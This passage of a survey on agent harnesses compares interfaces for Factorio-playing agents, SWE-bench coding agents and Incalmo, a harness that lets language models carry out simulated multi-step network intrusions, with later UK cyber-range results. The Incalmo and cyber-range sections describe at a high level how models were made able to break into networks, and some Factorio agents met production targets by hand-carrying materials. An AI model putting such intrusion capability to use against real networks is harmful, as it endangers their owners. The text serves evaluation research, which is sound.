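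Models also got stuck repeating themselves. GPT-4o once misused the same function for 78 steps in a row, with the same error message each time. In one run, GPT-4o-mini failed to find any resources, stopped trying, and repeated its request for a reset 234 times. But the number of errors is a poor guide to ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs raised errors twice as often as GPT-4o-mini's (42% against 21%), and 56% of steps in successful lab-play runs raised an error from which the model recovered.

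### Failures of the model and of the interface

A model can fail because it doesn't understand the game or because it doesn't understand the functions. GPT-4o-mini's failed search for resources shows how hard it can be to tell which. In one of its last attempts, it called `get_resource_patch` with a guessed position, believing this would search a large area. The function returned an error because there was no stone at that exact position. Hopkins and colleagues' summary describes the function as finding a resource patch "within radius", which could easily suggest a wider search. The function meant for finding resources is `nearest`. A better model would probably have worked this out, but the same model might have too if it had been given a clearer description or an error message that recommended `nearest`.

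The notes on version 0.3 sort errors into types to try to separate the causes. Claude Opus 4.1's errors were almost all "pragmatic" (97.7%), meaning the code was valid but did not fit the state of the game. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, misunderstandings of the functions made up between 12% and 17% of errors. These figures suggest that the documentation causes only a minority of errors, but the categories don't show why a model made each error. Placing a machine on an occupied spot counts as a pragmatic error, for example, but the model may have made it because it had only coordinates where a human player would see a picture. Chen and colleagues' robot tests had a similar problem, and Claude Opus 5 did better in those tests when the harness gave positions relative to objects.

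Version 0.2 of the Factorio environment added simplified images of the map, but according to the team, vision models in 2025 were not yet good enough for the images to raise scores much.

Hopkins and colleagues did better than the models using the same Python functions for the same amount of game time, and they confirmed that every lab-play task is possible. The functions alone therefore do not explain the models' failures in lab-play. A human success rate would be a useful comparison, but the team did not measure one, whereas Fu and colleagues did for robots. The team was also unsure whether a person could finish the whole game through these functions in a reasonable time.

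### Later versions and the first rocket

The harness has a large effect in Factorio too. When a program fails halfway, it leaves a half-built factory, and models tend to spend many steps trying to repair it. Version 0.2 added backtracking, which restores the game to its state before the failed program so the model can try again with the error message. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lab-play success from 21.9% to 28.1%, nearly the score of the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If version 0.2 kept the original 24 tasks and four runs of each, the gain is only six more successes in 96 runs. Some were on tasks the model had never solved before, such as making electronic circuits. As with the dropped box of bolts, this kind of restart would not be possible in a real factory.

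Version 0.3 returned to a minimal harness without backtracking and tested the strongest models of September 2025. For the first time, models solved some of the harder half of the tasks. Claude did best, followed by GPT, Gemini and Grok. These results count a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8), so they are not comparable with the averages in the table above. Many successful agents had not fully automated their factories. They carried materials by hand or stored them in chests, which let a factory meet its target for a while. To limit this, the test leaves each factory alone for 60 seconds before measuring production. The team called frontier models "shockingly bad at playing Factorio" in human terms and expected the game to remain a hard test for the foreseeable future.

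Models have improved a great deal since then. Madden's *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (October 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time, with enemies turned off. The model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and played through a small Python library. The library enforces human limits in code, whereas Voyager relies on an instruction in its prompt not to cheat. The character can only reach nearby objects, and unexplored parts of the map stay hidden.

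Sol's factory still had the weakness that the version 0.3 team had described a year earlier. The model failed to connect some of the later production lines and launched the rocket only by repeatedly carrying supplies between them. GPT-5.5 had done much worse in Madden's earlier attempts, where it never managed to use conveyor belts. Madden used a different library from the one in the Factorio Learning Environment, so the rocket launch is not directly comparable with the lab-play scores. One successful run is also not enough to estimate a success rate.

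Progress in Factorio varies with the model and the harness. *Claude Plays Factorio* (April 2026), a hobbyist's report, describes an hour spent trying to get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to place a standard pair of coal drills through homemade tools.

### Growing and fixed libraries

Because Voyager's library grows, two runs of the same model soon have different tools. A high score shows that the model and harness together can accumulate useful code, but a late success may depend on a lucky early one. Researchers have to remove the library or give it to another agent to measure how much it contributes, and Wang and colleagues did both.

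A fixed library is better for comparing models, though a different set of functions could raise or lower all the scores. A set that resembled the tools one model was trained on could even change the ranking.

The Factorio functions can change between versions. To add one, a developer writes a Python function for the model to call and a matching Lua action for the game server. The environment then includes the new function in the documentation for later runs. Scores from before and after such a change are not strictly comparable.

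Models can also extend the Factorio library during a run, since the interpreter keeps any function they define. In version 0.3 only Gemini 2.5 Pro did this regularly, though the team expects stronger coding models to do it more often. The prompt may partly explain why the others did not. The original paper's prompt encourages reusable helper functions but ends with the instruction "Do not encapsulate your code in a function", while Voyager's prompt requires functions general enough to reuse. If version 0.3 kept the original wording, the models that wrote no functions may have been following that instruction.

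## SWE-agent: an interface designed for repairing code

Users of open-source software report bugs as "issues", written descriptions of what went wrong. Fixing a bug requires finding the faulty lines among many files and changing them. The benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks built from real issues in 12 Python projects. A model receives the issue and the project's files, and solves the task if its changes pass tests it cannot see. Two smaller versions are also common. Lite has 300 tasks, and Verified has 500 tasks that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and correct tests.

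Early systems searched for the files that best matched the issue and had the model write a repair in a single reply. The best solved 3.8% of the full set. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo work step by step and solved 12.5%. Its harness runs on top of the Linux shell, a program that carries out typed commands and already lets a model read, search and change any file. But programmers rarely work in a bare shell, because code editors suit them better, and Yang and colleagues reasoned that a model would also benefit from an interface designed for its strengths and weaknesses. They called this an agent-computer interface.

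### Viewing, searching and editing

Ordinary shell commands can be hard for a model to use. `cat` prints a whole file, which can fill the context window with irrelevant code. A person can skim a long printout, but a model has to process all of it and may be distracted by it. `sed` can change a file, but it needs precise arguments and prints nothing to confirm the change.

In SWE-agent, the command `open` shows 100 lines of a file, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model moves this window with `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` and `goto`. Three other commands search for file names or for text within files. If a search has more than 50 matches, the harness shows none of them and suggests a narrower search. The harness also tracks the open file and the model's position in it, so the model doesn't have to calculate which lines to request next.

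The `edit` command replaces a range of lines, runs a linter (a program that finds errors in code without running it) and displays the result, all in one action. If the new code has a syntax error or uses an undefined name, the harness undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the rejected version and the original. Yang and colleagues found that all three were useful. Without the rejected version, for example, the model more often repeated the same faulty command.

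This check also restricts the order in which the model can make edits. To remove an argument from a function, the model must remove every use of the argument first or in the same edit. Otherwise, the linter finds an undefined name and the harness rejects the change.

To save space, the harness replaces all but the five latest outputs with a one-line note such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)". The prompt includes a worked example and tips that Yang and colleagues wrote after watching the model fail on practice tasks. One tip is to use `goto 583` instead of scrolling repeatedly. To add a command, a developer writes a Bash or Python function with a short description and lists the file in the configuration. The harness then includes the description in the prompt.

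### One repair, step by step

One published run repairs a bug in Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. Each request names a method, such as GET. Another program had passed this name as bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`. The function `builtin_str` turned it into text that included the letter b and the quotation marks, and the server responded with a "not found" error. GPT-4 Turbo fixed the bug with ten commands:

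| Step | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_file "sessions.py"` | Two matches, one of them in a build folder |
| 2 | `open requests/sessions.py` | The first 100 of 671 lines |
| 3 | `search_file "builtin_str"` | Matches on lines 16 and 428 |
| 4 | `goto 428` | The code around the faulty line |
| 5 | `edit 428:428`, with new code | The changed code, with no linter errors |
| 6 | `create reproduce_issue.py` | A new, empty file |
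| 7 | `edit 1:1`, with a test script | The finished script |
| 8 | `python reproduce_issue.py` | Status 200, meaning the request worked |
| 9 | `rm reproduce_issue.py` | The script is deleted |
| 10 | `submit` | The harness collects the changes |

Apart from a comment, the code from step 5 is:

```
if isinstance(method, bytes):
    method = method.decode('ascii')
method = builtin_str(method)
```

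The first two lines turn bytes into ordinary text, so `builtin_str` no longer adds the extra characters. The repair passed the hidden tests, but the project's developers fixed the bug more neatly by replacing `builtin_str` with `to_native_string`, an existing function that does the same conversion. That name appears on line 21 of the file, which the model had seen in step 2. The model also never ran its test script on the faulty code, so it didn't confirm that the script could detect the bug.

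### What each part contributed

Yang and colleagues changed one part of the interface at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 Lite tasks. They also tested a plain shell.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five outputs | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
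| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Plain shell with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Plain shell without a worked example | 7.3% |

The full interface solved 21 more tasks than the plain shell, a gain of 7 percentage points. Yang and colleagues' introduction gives the gain as 10.7 points, but in that comparison the full interface had a worked example and the shell did not. Across six runs, the full interface scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the larger differences in the table.

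The one-at-a-time search works like search in editors such as Vim. A person stops at the first useful match, but GPT-4 Turbo often called `next` until it had seen every match, which used up its budget or its context window. It did better with no search commands than with this one.

Without the edit command, the rest of the interface was no better than a plain shell. Good viewing and searching apparently help little if the model can't make changes reliably. Even with the command, 52% of runs on the full benchmark included at least one rejected edit. The model eventually succeeded in 90.5% of the edits it began, but this fell to 57.2% after one rejection. Part of this drop may be because the rejected edits were harder.

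Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the failed Lite runs by cause. About 23% ended in a series of failed edits, which a better editor might prevent. In 52%, the model wrote a repair that was wrong or too narrow, which is more likely a limit of the model than of the interface.

The gain over the plain shell came mostly from better elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo could already do nearly everything the special commands allowed, so its plain-shell score understated how many bugs it could repair.

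### Agentless: a fixed sequence of steps

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether the model needed to choose its own actions at all. Their program always follows the same sequence and calls the model to do particular steps:

1. The model reads the issue and a list of the project's files, and picks the files most likely to need changes. The program combines these with the results of a text-similarity search and keeps three files.
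2. The model sees an outline of those files and picks the relevant classes and functions.
3. The model reads that code and marks the places to edit. It does this four times.
4. For each of the four sets of places, the model writes ten possible repairs, which makes 40 in total.
5. The model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program discards those that do not detect it in the original code and keeps the most common of the rest.
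6. The program runs the project's existing tests and the new test on the repairs, then submits the most common repair among those that did best.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of the Lite tasks at an average cost of $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. Xia and colleagues argue that agents of the time made poor decisions when left to choose their own actions, and that one mistake could make all the later steps go wrong.

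The fixed sequence may not explain the whole difference, because Agentless chooses from 40 repairs while SWE-agent produces only one. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times with GPT-4 Turbo, at least one run succeeded on 32.7% of tasks. SWE-agent would therefore have matched Agentless if it could always choose the best of its six attempts.

Agentless's own way of choosing is far from perfect. Agentless produced a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but the developers' correct repair passed only 94 of those tests. Xia and colleagues also found that the issue contained the exact solution in 4.3% of the Lite tasks and lacked information needed to solve the task in 10%.

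### mini-SWE-agent: only a shell

The SWE-bench team later built mini-SWE-agent to compare models under equal conditions, using what they call "just a simple ReAct agent loop". It keeps SWE-agent's loop but drops the special viewer, search and edit commands. The default ranking for SWE-bench Verified on the benchmark's website now uses mini-SWE-agent.

With a shell alone, a model could make the developers' repair to Requests in one call:

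```
sed -i 's/builtin_str(method)/to_native_string(method)/' \
  requests/sessions.py && git diff
```

The first command changes the line without printing anything, and `git diff` then displays the change. This takes one step where SWE-agent needed several, but the model must get the syntax right and include the check itself, and no linter will undo a mistake.

A small harness is also cheap to run. In August 2025, SWE-bench (2025) put the cost of reproducing its GPT-5-mini results at $18, or about four cents a task. Even under equal conditions, however, the test favors models that have had more training with a shell.

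### How the scores have changed

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of agent harnesses, collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows some of them, and its last row gives a later result from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o | Agentless | 38.8% |
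| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent with added tools | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% |

The two GPT-4o scores come from public reports, not from a controlled experiment by Guo and colleagues. They differ by 15.6 points, close to the 13.7-point gap that Xia and colleagues reported on Lite. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap between a later SWE-agent setup and Agentless was less than two points. A better model may gain less from a fixed sequence, but the change in SWE-agent's tools could also explain the smaller gap.

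The scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 come from the SWE-bench team's own shell-only ranking. Opus 4.5 led that ranking in February 2026 with 76.8% at a high reasoning setting, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Guo and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% at a medium setting, so a small part of its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet may come from extra reasoning. Most of the lead must still come from the models, because the harness remained minimal.

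By September 2026, scores on the benchmark had almost no room left to improve. Claude Opus 5 led at 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all with mini-SWE-agent. First and third place were four tasks apart. Vals AI has since archived its ranking, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* links to OpenAI's explanation of why it no longer uses the test.

The scores may overstate how well models would repair new bugs. The issues and their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. Willison's breakdown also shows that 231 of the 500 tasks come from one project, Django. But current models don't need SWE-agent's special commands to do well on this test.

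### Six interfaces with similar powers

Even if two interfaces lead to the same success rate, one may be more reliable or cheaper. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, compared six ways of giving a coding agent nearly the same powers:

- **Shell only**, as in mini-SWE-agent.
- **Shell and simple tools**, with separate tools to search, view part of a file, replace text and create a file.
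- **Shell and plain-language search**, where the model describes what it is looking for and a second copy of the same model searches with ordinary shell commands.
- **Shell and hypothesis tracker**, which lets the model record possible causes of the bug and its confidence in each.
- **Shell and scratchpad**, which lets the model write free-form notes.
- **Python only**, where every action is a piece of Python code.

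Agents can also act by writing Python code, similar to the way models control robots in Code as Policies. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed this approach, called CodeAct, for language-model agents in general. Python actions raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points over tool calls written as text or JSON, and needed up to 30% fewer actions.

Xu and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen3Coder-30B, the larger open model Kimi K2.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 65 tasks from SWE-bench Live, a version designed to limit the chance that models have seen the answers. Each model attempted each task ten times with each interface, for a total of 11,700 runs.

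Each model's average success rate was similar across the six interfaces. Xu and colleagues expected this because the interfaces offer similar capabilities. But SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by more than half, even though it also added few capabilities to the shell. The results probably differ partly because newer models are better at using a shell. SWE-agent's linter, which Xu and colleagues' simple tools lack, may also have contributed.

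#### Consistency

The interfaces differed more in how reliably the models repeated a success. Xu and colleagues measured this with pass^k. For a task with c successes in n attempts, they estimated the chance that k attempts all succeed by dividing the number of ways to choose k successes by the number of ways to choose any k attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With ten attempts and k = 9, a task scores 1 if all ten attempts succeed, 0.1 if nine do, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average over all 65 tasks as a percentage.

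| Interface | Qwen3Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 2.0% | 26.6% | 25.2% |
| Shell and simple tools | 9.4% | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| Shell and plain-language search | 3.2% | 23.5% | 29.5% |
| Shell and hypothesis tracker | 3.1% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| Shell and scratchpad | 1.7% | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| Python only | 0.2% | 24.9% | 25.2% |

Only the simple tools improved consistency for all three models. The paper's headline claim that structured tools improve consistency "by up to 4.7×" is based on Qwen's rise from 2.0% to 9.4%. That is an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or from about one task to six. When Xu and colleagues ran each task 30 times, Qwen's score rose from 2.7% to 8.7%, a factor of 3.2. The benefit for Qwen therefore seems real, but the multiple is unstable because the starting score is so low.

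The simple tools probably helped Qwen by preventing mistakes in its commands. With only a shell, it made 3.1 errors per run, compared with about 0.5 for Sonnet and 0.4 for Kimi. The tools reduced Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. But errors such as naming a file that doesn't exist rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools report mistakes that can go unreported in a shell. Xu and colleagues did not test whether fewer errors caused the gain in consistency.

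#### Exploration

Plain-language search led the models to read more varied files across attempts at the same task. Xu and colleagues measured this variation with the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all files read in a pair of attempts that were read in only one of them. The distance rose for all three models, probably because they varied the wording of their searches more in plain language than in shell commands.

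To test whether the extra reading was useful, Xu and colleagues counted a file as relevant if at least three successful runs with each interface had read it. The share of relevant files that the models read rose from 40.6% to 45.2% for Qwen, from 54.8% to 60.1% for Kimi, and from 57.8% to 64.3% for Sonnet. The abstract's "more than 11%" is a relative increase, and it holds for Qwen and Sonnet but not quite for Kimi (9.7%). The models also read more irrelevant files, and their final repairs hardly became more varied.

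#### Steps and tokens

The headline figures for Python actions are 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens, but the savings varied between models. Average steps fell from 77 to 46 for Qwen (40%), from 80 to 55 for Sonnet (31%), and from 65 to 47 for Kimi (28%), so the 41.6% figure is close to the best case and well above the average.

Fewer steps save many tokens because the model receives the whole conversation again at every step. If a run has T steps and each adds s tokens, the model reads roughly

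s · T(T − 1) / 2

tokens of past conversation in total. In the shell, Qwen's 77 steps added about 400 tokens each, which gives 1.17 million tokens. In Python, its 46 steps added about 630 each, which gives 0.65 million. The total falls by 44% even though each step is longer. The measured saving for Qwen was larger, about 0.8 million tokens per run, probably because a few very long runs raise the shell average.

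Python saves steps because a model can search several files, change one and run a test in a single action. But it adds almost no new abilities. Xu and colleagues inspected 100 of the Python actions and found that 97 did something a model could also do with a shell.

The simple tools increased input tokens by 20% for the stronger models, Kimi and Sonnet. These models often combined several operations in one shell command, and separate tools split this work into more steps. Qwen seldom combined operations, and its input tokens fell by 32% because it made fewer errors with the simple tools. A developer choosing tools for a strong model may therefore have to accept some extra cost in exchange for consistency.

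#### Note-taking

The scratchpad and the hypothesis tracker had little effect. The models wrote much the same reasoning in the scratchpad as they did without it. Most runs with the tracker recorded one hypothesis or none, so the models rarely used it to compare explanations. Both tools only store text, so these results don't rule out benefits from tools that retrieve information or require the model to consider alternatives.

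Xu and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with Qwen and Kimi on other coding tasks, including adding features. The simple tools again improved consistency overall, and Python again reduced the number of steps. When the models were adding features, plain-language search made almost no difference to how widely they read.

### Planning and memory

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also varied the parts of a harness separately in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a harness with a fixed loop and changed its planning tool, action tools and way of shortening old conversation. They tested Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Five ways of handling old conversation, each with four limits on the context window, gave 160 combinations of model, test and settings. Removing the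 planning tool or the predefined action tools added 16 more.

Shortening older parts of the conversation helped most when the context window was small, mainly because it kept runs from ending for lack of space. The most efficient method first replaced old tool outputs with short notes, as SWE-agent does, and asked the model for a summary only if it still needed more space. A tool for retrieving the deleted outputs did not improve accuracy, because the models rarely used it.

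The planning tool changed the models' behavior, unlike the note-taking tools that Xu and colleagues tested. Weaker models kept working long enough to attempt a repair and solved more tasks. Stronger models solved about as many as before but did less unnecessary checking after editing. The planning tool may have had more effect than the note-taking tools because Fan and colleagues' harness prompts the model for a plan at the start and shows it again at every step, so the model can't ignore it.

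Predefined tools for reading, searching and editing files helped models that were weak at using a shell. Models that were good with a shell did well without them and cost much less to run, especially on the command-line tasks. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' results for Qwen and the two stronger models.

The comparison doesn't isolate the tools themselves, because Fan and colleagues' harness also blocks edits to files the model hasn't read and checks Python code for errors after each edit. Such checks can matter as much as the editing commands. In SWE-agent, the syntax check alone accounted for three of the seven points that separated the full interface from a plain shell.

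## Incalmo: a task layer for simulated network intrusions

Companies hire security experts, called red teams, to break into their networks and report the weak points. The work is expensive, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tried to automate it with language models. An intruder usually has to pass through several computers before reaching anything valuable, so a model must get a long series of moves right. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, found that models working from a shell almost never did. They then built Incalmo, a harness in which the model plans with five high-level tasks and ordinary programs carry them out.

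### Why the shell was not enough

Of the earlier setups that Singer and colleagues tried, the best gave the model a shell on a computer with standard security tools, along with a prompt written with an expert's help. They compared its logs with reference solutions. Between 47% and 90% of the model's actions were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. When the model attempted something relevant, it got the details wrong 6% to 41% of the time.

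The transcript also filled up with details. In one run, 108 shell commands added 54,000 tokens to the context window, and about a fifth of the text was a single list of file paths. SWE-agent had the same problem when a model printed whole files, and addressed it by showing the model less at a time. Singer and colleagues instead moved most of the information out of the conversation and took the low-level commands away from the model.

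### Tasks, programs and services

Incalmo's five tasks match the stages security professionals usually use to describe an intrusion, from surveying a network to copying data out of it. The model requests these tasks by writing short Python functions, much as models do in Code as Policies. Each function returns either a list of tasks to carry out or a list of questions about the network.

A separate program carries out each task by picking the low-level actions, running them in order and reporting the result. In the standard version, these programs contain no language model.

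Two services help the model decide what to request. The first, a state-query service, stores each known computer as an object with its properties and connections. After each task, Incalmo's code extracts new facts from the output and updates these objects. The model can query the service about individual computers.

The other service uses this record to suggest possible next steps. It searches all the routes that the known facts allow and recalculates them as the record grows. Singer and colleagues found this simple search fast enough for networks with hundreds of computers. The programs behind the tasks also consult both services, so the same program can work on networks with different layouts. They use a third service to maintain contact with the computers that Incalmo already controls.

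Developers can extend the system by adding a task to the list or by replacing the program behind an existing task. Replacing the program is useful for measurement because it lets a researcher vary the quality of the execution without changing what the model sees.

### The test and its three metrics

Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers. They designed ten by hand, basing some on real incidents, and generated the other 30 with a program that ensured each goal was reachable. Every network contains several "critical assets", which are either data to copy or important computers to take control of. Claude Sonnet 4 had five trials on each network with Incalmo and five with the shell and expert prompt. Each trial lasted up to 75 minutes.

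Let C be the set of critical assets in a network and G_t the set that the model obtained in trial t. The three metrics for that network are:

- **Success** is 1 if G_t contains at least one asset in at least one trial, and 0 otherwise.
- **Reliability** is the number of trials, from 0 to 5, in which G_t contains at least one asset.
- **TotalAcquisition** is |G₁ ∪ … ∪ G₅| / |C|, the share of all assets that the model obtained in the five trials combined.

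Suppose a network has ten assets. A model obtains A and B in one trial, B and C in another, and nothing in the remaining three. It scores 1 for Success, 2 for Reliability and 30% for TotalAcquisition, although it never obtained more than 20% of the assets in a single trial.

| Result for Claude Sonnet 4 | Networks with Incalmo (of 40) | Networks with the shell (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one trial | 37 | 3 |
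| At least one asset in every trial | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the assets, all trials combined | 21 | 0 |
| All of the assets, all trials combined | 9 | 0 |

The headline comparison of 37 networks to 3 uses the most lenient measure, a form of pass@5 in which obtaining one asset in any of five trials counts as success. This is reasonable for a red team, since a single stolen database is a serious breach. But it is a poor guide to how thoroughly a model can examine a network, and Incalmo's record there is mixed. In 31 of the 40 networks, it missed at least one asset in all five trials.

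However, the two harnesses rank in the same order whichever metric is used. The shell yielded at most 24% of the assets in any network, and it never succeeded where Incalmo failed.

Some of Incalmo's failures were planning errors. The model sometimes stopped after obtaining one asset, and in many trials it did not ask the suggestion service for the remaining routes. Fan and colleagues' coding agents had likewise made little use of a tool for retrieving old outputs. In the three networks where Incalmo failed completely, the model had to survey the network from more than one position, and it did not seem to understand that the results could differ by position.

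### Removing the tasks or the services

The Incalmo and shell setups differ in nearly everything. For example, the programs behind Incalmo's tasks come with a library of tested procedures, whereas a model in the shell often wrote its own. Comparing the two setups therefore does not show which part of Incalmo was responsible for the difference in results, so Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo separately and ran ten models, from GPT-4o mini to Sonnet 4, on the ten hand-designed networks.

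| Setup | What the model could request | Access to the two services | Networks with success (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Five high-level tasks | Yes | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| No services for the model | Five high-level tasks | No | 1 to 5 fewer |
| No high-level tasks | 19 low-level actions | Yes | 0 for every model |
| Shell and expert prompt | Any shell command | No | 2 for the best model |

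The version with 19 low-level actions is the most informative. These actions, such as reading a file, mirror the library that Incalmo's own programs use to carry out the high-level tasks. The networks were the same and the model could still query both services, so it had roughly the same powers as before, but it now had to choose each action, fill in its arguments and put the actions in a workable order. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. This suggests that Incalmo's advantage did not come only from better tools, because models with direct access to those tools should then have kept some of it.

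Models did even worse with the low-level version than with the shell, which Sonnet 4 had used to succeed on two of these networks. This may be because the fixed list of actions ruled out the workarounds that models can improvise in a shell, without offering the convenience of high-level tasks.

A score of zero for every model also does not show how close each came to succeeding. Because errors compound over a long series of actions, a model could handle most steps correctly and still never obtain an asset. Fu and colleagues' robot tests removed high-level functions in stages, so they show the same effect more gradually.

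Work on ordinary network administration suggests something similar. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that compares different levels of abstraction for agents managing a network, cites earlier evidence that models translate requirements into high-level targets more easily than into raw configuration. That study tested only translation, so its models did not have to act on the results or recover from mistakes.

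Removing the model's access to the services reduced performance less. This ablation probably understates the services' importance, because the programs that carry out the tasks still used them. It measures their contribution to the model's planning but not to execution.

### Putting a model behind the tasks

High-level tasks could help because they give the model a better vocabulary for planning, or because reliable code carries out each task. To separate these explanations, Singer and colleagues kept the five tasks but replaced the programs with language-model agents. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the planning, and other copies of it turned each task into low-level commands, with at most ten exchanges per task.

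The system failed on all three test networks when all five programs were replaced, so the vocabulary alone was not enough, at least for Sonnet 3.5. When only one was replaced, the system could succeed on all three networks, depending on the program. The limit of ten exchanges may have caused some of the failures by stopping agents before they finished their tasks.

These results make it hard to credit the full system's score to the model. The tested programs supplied technical knowledge that the models of the time lacked or could not apply reliably, so much of the gain came from extending the models' capabilities rather than eliciting them. But the programs could not choose a goal or react to an unexpected result. Caldera, a conventional red-team system with over 1,000 actions and no language model, also made little progress on these networks. A fairer baseline for the model's planning would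 be a simple rule that follows the suggestion service's advice inside Incalmo.

### Small models and large ones

Incalmo also narrowed the differences between models. Singer and colleagues tested a smaller model from each developer with Incalmo and a larger one with the shell. The smaller models succeeded on nine of the ten networks and the larger ones on two. The smaller models obtained every asset on five networks, while the larger ones did so on none. Singer and colleagues conclude that in this field the right abstractions matter more than model size.

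That conclusion fits the models they tested, but neither setup is a good way to rank models by their skill at network intrusion. Nearly all of them scored close to zero with the shell, and all scored between six and nine with Incalmo. Some of the remaining differences were in efficiency. In one trial, Claude Haiku 3.5 lost 35 minutes repeating work it had already completed on 15 computers.

### How far the results carry over

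None of the 40 networks had defenders who could notice the intrusion and respond. This favors a harness that works quickly and openly, which might lose its advantage against a security team. The test also included only known types of weakness, for which Incalmo's library could hold a ready procedure.

The same researchers built the harness and the test, so the two may fit each other unusually well. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2025 account of the first version that the team had built some of the tooling with these scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new tools. The 30 generated networks make this less of a concern for layouts, since nobody arranged them by hand to suit Incalmo. The library may still fit the test too closely, because the generator draws on a set of weaknesses that the researchers chose.

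Singer and colleagues could not include OpenAI's reasoning models in the baseline because the models' safeguards led them to refuse the work. The 75-minute limit may also have held back models using the shell more than those using Incalmo, because Incalmo's programs complete in seconds what a model would otherwise have to work out command by command.

### Later models with standard tools

Within months, newer models could do some of this work without Incalmo. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on "a minority of the networks" with only a shell and standard open-source tools (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*).

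Anthropic also compared three setups on a simulation of the network of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Sonnet 3.5 with a shell examined its own computer, judged the environment too restricted and stopped before finding the target network. The same model completed the task with Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 completed it with a shell in two of five trials.

Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the intrusion if something else handled the low-level actions, but lacked the technical knowledge and persistence to carry it out. If so, Incalmo's programs made up for abilities that the next generations of models partly acquired. Sonnet 3.5's shell score was a fair measure of its ability with that interface, but it understated what the model could do with better software.

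The gap had not closed completely. Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in Anthropic's test. Singer and colleagues' lenient metric would also count two successes in five trials as full Success, though the Reliability score would be only 2. The weakness in the Equifax simulation had been public since 2017, so the model could have drawn on its training data.

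### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the same kind of ability on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* counts how many of the 32 steps of a corporate intrusion a model completes, which gives partial credit where Singer and colleagues' Success metric would give none. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (released August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026). The best single run across all models and budgets completed 22 steps. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so a low score can partly reflect the test's token limit rather than the model's ability.

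In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which the security firm SpecterOps helped build and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no route the designers planted for the model to find.

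On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
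| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models built and repaired some of their own tools during the runs, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Incalmo's developers had written such tools in advance because earlier models could not reliably write them. The models in these runs worked without human help, but they still used a harness.

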